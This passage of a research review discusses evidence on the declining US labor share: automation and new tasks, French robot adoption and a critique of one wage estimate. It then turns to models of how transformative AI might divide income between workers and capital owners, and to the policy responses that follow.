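| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

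Small contributions from shifts between industries and from changes in the relative cost of labor and capital make up the difference. Before 1987 there was plenty of automation, but new tasks offset its effect on labor demand almost exactly. After 1987, displacement by automation sped up and reinstatement through new tasks slowed, which together reduced the demand for labor by about 10 percent over three decades. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent.

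Weaker productivity growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the slowdown in pay growth, far more than the change in tasks. This is puzzling if automation was accelerating. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that much of the recent automation was "so-so," meaning that it replaced workers without raising productivity much, partly because the US tax code favors equipment over employees.

These estimates are indirect because Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks. For each industry, they took the change in the labor share and subtracted the part they would expect changes in wages and capital costs to cause, assuming an elasticity of 0.8. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. If an industry automated and created new tasks in the same five years, only the net change appears, so both effects could be larger than the estimates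 in the table.

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the method also counts as displacement anything else that lowers an industry's labor share. If firms raise their markups, for example, it attributes the resulting fall to automation. Because the decomposition assumes competitive markets, it can't show whether automation or market power caused the decline.

The paper does offer outside evidence for its reading. The measured shift against labor was larger in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and smaller in those with more new job titles. It was also related to offshoring, which takes tasks away from domestic workers as automation does, but not to imports of finished goods from China. These correlations make it likely that automation accounts for part of the measured shift, but they don't show how much.

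### Counting new kinds of work

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured new work by job titles rather than by the labor share. The Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles that people write on census forms and adds a title when it becomes common enough. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. By comparing editions, the researchers estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The figure is approximate. The Bureau doesn't count the people under each title, so the researchers assumed that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held them.

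They then compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. A patent that resembled the tasks workers perform, such as one for an automatic mail-processing machine, counted as automation. A patent that resembled what an occupation produces, such as one for a method of strengthening fingernails, counted as augmentation, meaning it could make the occupation's output better or more varied. Only augmentation patents predicted where new job titles would appear.

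The two kinds of patent also had opposite effects on jobs. Ten percent more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while 10 percent more exposure to automation lowered it by about 0.42 percent. Total pay moved in the same direction as employment. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier.

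The study also supports the claim that the balance worsened. The estimated job losses from automation were larger after 1980 than before, and the gains from augmentation were smaller. The estimates for the earlier period are imprecise, though, and the researchers caution against firm conclusions about the change. Much of the new work before 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, low-paid services.

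Factors other than technology also affect how much new work appears. An aging population created demand for new kinds of care, and competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit. So a count of new titles doesn't measure only the reinstatement effect. It also can't be converted into points of labor share, because the study compares occupations and doesn't measure how income is divided in the whole economy.

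### Robots in French factories

Data on individual firms can show how the labor share changes after a specific investment in automation. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but those firms were large and employed about 20 percent of the sector's workers.

Compared with similar firms in the same industry, firms that adopted automation saw labor's share fall by 4.3 percentage points. Their value added rose by about 20 percent and their sales by about 14 percent. Hours worked rose by about 11 percent and hourly pay by about 1 percent, so total wages rose by about 12 percent, which was less than the rise in value added.

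When robot adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's hours worked fell by 2.5 percent and its value added fell by about 2 percent, though the value-added estimate is imprecise. The firm's labor share didn't change, as the task model predicts for firms that haven't automated. Combining the gains at firms that adopted robots with the losses at their competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the robots bought in these years reduced employment in the affected industries by 3.2 percent. Another comparison, across broader industries, gives a loss of 1.2 percent.

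Firms that bought robots may have been about to expand anyway, so the robots may not have caused all the growth in their sales and hours. The fall in their labor share is harder to explain that way, because adopters started with about the same labor share as other firms. The employment estimate also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods may have created elsewhere in the economy.

The labor share in French manufacturing fell by 0.93 points over these years, although the average firm's labor share rose, the same pattern researchers had found in the United States. Most of the French decline came from large firms whose labor shares fell after they bought robots, and very little came from those firms growing larger. The apparent shift of sales toward firms with low labor shares in the superstar explanation can therefore be automation at firms that were already large.

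### Has the falling share raised wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the decline has been good for the average American wage. They start from the same equation, where the wage equals the labor share times output per hour. When automation lowers the share, workers get a smaller fraction of output, but output per hour rises. The wage is highest where a further 1 percent fall in the share would raise output per hour by 1 percent. According to their theorem, the labor share that maximizes the wage depends only on capital per hour of labor, provided the economy is competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output.

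Autor and Kausik fitted an equation for output to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. They conclude that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US share would raise wages there by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

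The theorem doesn't establish whether any country's share is too high. That depends on the equation for output, and the equation has a serious flaw. When the elasticity is one, it reduces to

output per hour = A × k^(1 − labor share)

where k is capital per hour of labor and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't explain. Take an economy with $200 of capital per hour and let the labor share fall from 60 to 55 percent, with A held constant. Output rises by a factor of 200^0.05, or about 30 percent, and the wage rises by 19 percent. Now count the same capital in thousands of dollars, so that k is 0.2. Output falls by 8 percent and the wage falls by 15 percent. A change of units cannot affect anybody's pay.

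Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, which is close enough to one that the problem remains. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars and the elasticity stays at 0.92, the 2.4 percent gain becomes a loss of about 2 percent, and the contribution to US wage growth changes from 16 percent to roughly minus 16 percent.

The problem comes from holding A constant while the labor share changes. A's value depends on the units of capital, so holding it constant is a different assumption when capital is measured in dollars than when it is measured in thousands of dollars. In the task model, the gain from automation depends on the ratio of a worker's cost to a machine's cost for the same task, which has no units. Autor and Kausik's equation has k in place of that ratio, so measuring capital in dollars amounts to assuming that machines do newly automated tasks at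 one two-hundredth of labor's cost. Autor and Kausik may also misattribute some of the gains from automation, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model those gains show up as higher total factor productivity, which Autor and Kausik count separately.

Autor and Kausik acknowledge that their estimate also depends on the assumption of competitive markets. If labor's share fell because firms gained power over prices or wages, workers lost part of their share without any increase in output in return. Markups have probably risen somewhat, so even a sound version of the estimate would apply to only part of the decline. They are right that wages can rise while labor's share falls, but their figures don't show how often this happens or how much wages rise when it does.

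Alex Tabarrok makes a more modest case in Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026). He accepts that the share has fallen but denies that this proves a transfer from workers to owners. Inflation-adjusted total compensation is higher than ever and has grown fairly steadily outside recessions. He also points out that the labor share reached local highs in the recessions of 2008 and 2020 because total income was shrinking faster than pay, though few workers would have preferred those years. He writes that the data are consistent with more productive capital raising both output and pay, but don't prove it.

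Tabarrok's picture of steady growth in compensation depends partly on the measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that private-sector pay per capita hardly grew between 2000 and 2017. Total compensation grows with the population, and pay per capita falls when more people retire, so neither measure tracks the typical worker's wage. Tabarrok reports that compensation per member of the labor force is noisier than total compensation but looks similar.

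Tabarrok concedes that workers would have earned more if output had grown just as much and labor's share had stayed constant, but he dismisses the comparison as pointless. He is right if automation caused both the extra output and the lower share, since workers could not have had the extra output without the lower share. But if higher markups caused part of the decline, the comparison is fair for that part, because output would have been at least as high without the higher markups.

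## How would transformative AI divide income between workers and owners?

The US labor share began to fall about two decades before companies started using generative AI, so AI could have affected only the last part of the decline. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr dates the start to 2001 and says the fall was particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

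So far there is little sign that it did. In the same November 2026 speech (Reuters, 2026), Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers, though he thought AI might be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record-low share largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, traces them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. That is an informed judgment, not an estimate of AI's effect.

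Employment figures can't settle the matter either way, since the French manufacturers that bought robots hired more people while their labor share fell.

### If machines can do every task

Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. One argument is that it would push the labor share toward zero, because a machine that can do everything a worker can is in effect another worker, and firms can keep building more of them. Workers would earn half of all income if there were one such machine per worker, and 1 percent if there were 99.

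Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why capital accumulation has so far tended to raise wages and limit capital's share of income. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and the hands become more valuable. Robots that need no human workers would stay useful as their numbers grew, and their owners' share of income would rise toward 100 percent. Trammell and Patel assume full automation and don't predict when it will arrive.

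In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to that point. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. Their task model is like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, but it ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. In the tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a worker. All tasks are needed, and doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

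The table applies their equations to an economy with one unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

| | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 60% |
| Automation runs ahead | 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Capital catches up | 60% | 9 | 5.0 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Full automation | 100% | 9 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |
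| More capital | 100% | 99 | 100.0 | 1.00 | 1% |

In the second row, displaced workers have crowded into the remaining tasks until they are no scarcer than machines, so a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. In the third row, capital has grown while the set of human tasks has stayed the same, so labor is scarce again, and both the wage and the labor share are higher than at the start. Full automation permanently removes that scarcity, so the wage stops growing even as output keeps growing with the stock of machines.

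Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, which seems plausible because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. In simulations where full automation takes five or 20 years, wages collapse before automation is complete. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a long-run growth rate of 18 percent a year for the 20-year scenario, with a dramatic fall in the labor share. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they recover once enough capital has accumulated.

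*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about the labor share by assuming that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. Because compute grows and the number of people doesn't, leaving any bottleneck entirely to people would eventually hold back the whole economy, so AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work.

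At that point a worker is worth the compute that would be needed to replace them. This gives a ceiling:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that existing computers could together perform about 10^21, and that the total might one day reach 10^54. At 10^54, the labor share would be indistinguishable from zero. But existing computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion would require capacity to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year, and the maximum labor share would then still be 50 percent. These figures assume that AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, and if it needs fewer, the maximum would fall sooner.

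### Would wages fall too?

Korinek and Suh expect wages to collapse under full automation, while Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce exactly what they did before AGI. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them there would raise total output. In a competitive economy that move would already have happened, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much as they could produce inside it.

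The two results differ because they compare full automation with different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, and labor is its only input. In the table above, a worker with no machines would produce 1, which is also the wage under full automation. Workers earn more than that in the first row because they are scarce and have other people's machines to work with.

Real workers are closer to the first row, because they depend on land, buildings and equipment that mostly belong to someone else. A zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for these resources. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails in that case. He argues that the total income from wages and such resources would still rise, but this would mainly help workers who own some of the resources. Even if total wages rise, individual workers can suddenly lose income when AI becomes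 able to do the last task that only they could do.

AI that falls short of full automation could easily raise wages while lowering labor's share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that it raises wages unless firms can substitute it for labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

A simpler case shows why the thresholds for a falling wage and a falling labor share differ. Suppose buildings and ordinary machines are fixed in quantity and always receive a third of income, while AI and labor divide the rest. More AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above one, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above three. Between one and three, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income. But standard estimates of the elasticity are based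 on earlier machines, and AI that can do most of a worker's job may be a much closer substitute.

### Why labor might keep a large share

The strongest reason to doubt that the labor share would fall to zero is that some necessary tasks may still require people. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", because output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly, however good machines become at the others. In the economy in the table, suppose machines can do 99 percent of tasks and only people can do the last 1 percent. Once there are about 9,800 units of capital per unit of labor, workers receive half of all income. If machines then become able to do the last 1 percent too, the labor share drops to about 0.01 percent.

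Restrepo argues that no essential task can remain human work forever, because the more valuable a task becomes, the more compute it is worth using to automate it. This holds if AI can do the task with a finite amount of compute, but not if law or custom requires a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call jobs with such a requirement "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

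Customers may also simply prefer people. Philip Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with a formula for how much satisfaction someone gets from machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. As these goods become plentiful, people tire of them, and their price falls faster than their quantity grows. With labor fixed at one unit, human services take 20 percent of spending when there are 3 units of capital, 52 percent when there are 5 and 99 percent when there are 10. A mild taste for human performers could therefore keep the labor share high in a very rich economy.

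Trammell still expects the labor share to approach zero. Other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. Some people will never tire of spending on longer lives or charity, and rival armies will always want more equipment than each other. People also have limited time, and going to a concert leaves less of it for machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 percent, so human services of this kind would have to grow enormously to keep the labor share high. Trammell's objections make a high labor share less likely, but both sides are guessing how people will spend vastly larger incomes. If the share did stay high because of a few star performers, most workers would gain little.

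New tasks have restored the labor share before and may again. Korinek and Suh doubt that this can continue under AGI, because new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. For example, writing prompts for an AI system was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. A machine that can do all of those can do the new job as soon as it appears. This argument is convincing for AI that matches every human ability, but much less so for AI that lacks some of them.

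The change may also be slow. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, because firms would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks. Yet Yango cites figures showing that most people adopted generative AI within three years of its release, and that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Widespread use doesn't prove that firms are automating tasks profitably, and Daco doesn't yet attribute the productivity figures to AI. But Acemoglu based his forecast on estimates of what AI could do in 2023, so it has little bearing on AI that can do most work.

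### Who would receive the owners' income?

Suppose output grows tenfold while the labor share falls from 60 percent to 15. For every $100 the economy used to produce, workers received $60 and owners $40. It now produces $1,000, of which workers receive $150 and owners $850. Total pay is 2.5 times what it was, and owners' income is more than 21 times what it was. A household that lives on wages is better off than before, but a household with an equal share of the country's capital would be far richer.

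The wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half hold about 2 percent, according to EconoTimes's report on the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey. (Barr cited other Federal Reserve data in July that put the top tenth's share at 59 percent.) If capital income is divided in the same proportions as wealth in the survey, the top tenth's capital income rises in this example from 30 percent of all income to about 64 percent, and the bottom half's rises from 0.8 percent to 1.7 percent.

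Stock ownership is even more concentrated than wealth. Households between the median and the top tenth hold only 17 percent of publicly traded shares, and Trammell and Patel note that 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022. The poorer half of households hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots. Many AI companies also grow large before they sell shares to the public. Private firms now account for 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

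The division of income also depends on competition among AI companies. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026) describes two extremes. In one, AI becomes a cheap commodity and small businesses can use the best systems. In the other, a few firms dominate because they have the most data and computing power and use their own AI to improve the next generation of systems. Most of the returns then go to those firms' owners.

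Cheap AI would help consumers by lowering prices, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the labor share. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, the labor share falls to zero under full automation even though the models assume perfect competition and no monopoly profits. Competition limits what AI companies can charge, but the owners of the machines still collect the income the machines generate.

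For most countries, many of those owners would be foreign. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns its AI, like the United States, with one that pays license fees for it, like the United Kingdom. The simulation starts with fees of about an eighth of output, a deliberately cautious assumption, but they could reach a quarter if AI companies gain pricing power and take over whole jobs. Poor countries may also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. They have done so by importing equipment that made their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when production no longer needs workers.

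### Taxes, public funds and wider ownership

Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The main objection is that capital can leave. If investors put all their new money in a low-tax country and earn 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much capital as a high-tax one in about a decade. If they earn 100 percent a year, as they might when robots build robots, this will happen within a year.

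In Wossnig's simulation, wealth taxes reduce the Gini coefficient of wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, even with avoidance. (A coefficient of zero means everyone owns the same amount, and one means a single person owns everything.) But the simulation assumes that each percentage point of tax moves only 2 percent of household equity abroad, a figure based on how many rich people have emigrated in response to past wealth taxes. If Trammell and Patel are right about mobility, that figure is too low. A tax on residents' wealth also misses foreign owners, whom a country can reach only by taxing AI revenue where companies earn it.

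Some American politicians and executives would tax AI use directly, for example with a charge per token, the small unit of text that models process and companies bill for. Wossnig cites the objection that AI companies define their own tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service.

A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies or data centers and pay the returns to citizens. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land. This would spread the income without requiring anyone to save. It would also give whoever runs the government control of a huge part of the economy, and citizens would depend on that government for their income.

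Wider private ownership avoids this problem. Governments could give every child a grant of capital, make it easier for small savers to pool their money, or encourage fast-growing companies to list their shares earlier. Keeping ownership wide would be difficult, because some people would spend or lose their capital and, without wages, could not rebuild it. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend their assets, which would reduce people's control over what they own.

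### When governments no longer need workers

All of these policies need a government that wants to carry them out. Industrial economies gave workers power because factories, armies and tax offices depended on them, and some scholars credit that dependence with the spread of democracy. A government that can raise its revenue from data centers and defend itself with robots has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and workers can't put pressure on a company by striking if it has no employees. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of countries that rely on income from oil or minerals.

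Autor and Kausik make the same comparison. Mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares, wide gaps in wealth, and poor records on democratic freedom, and monarchs or small groups of oligarchs often control them. Weak institutions may explain part of this correlation, since they make it easier for a small group to seize the mineral revenue.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that people can have power because they can disrupt a society, even when it doesn't need their work, and that governments could deliberately keep power widely shared. They compare this to people going to the gym once their jobs stopped keeping them fit. They also think that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because high taxes would no longer discourage work that the economy needs. But this assumes that voters keep control during the transition, which the comparison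 with oil states puts in doubt.

Norway shows that resource wealth doesn't have to lead to oligarchy. It invests its oil profits in a sovereign wealth fund that Autor and Kausik think plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large offshore oil fields in 1969, and its economy has continued to need workers. Its experience is better evidence for setting up a fund while workers still have bargaining power than for expecting one to appear after they lose it.
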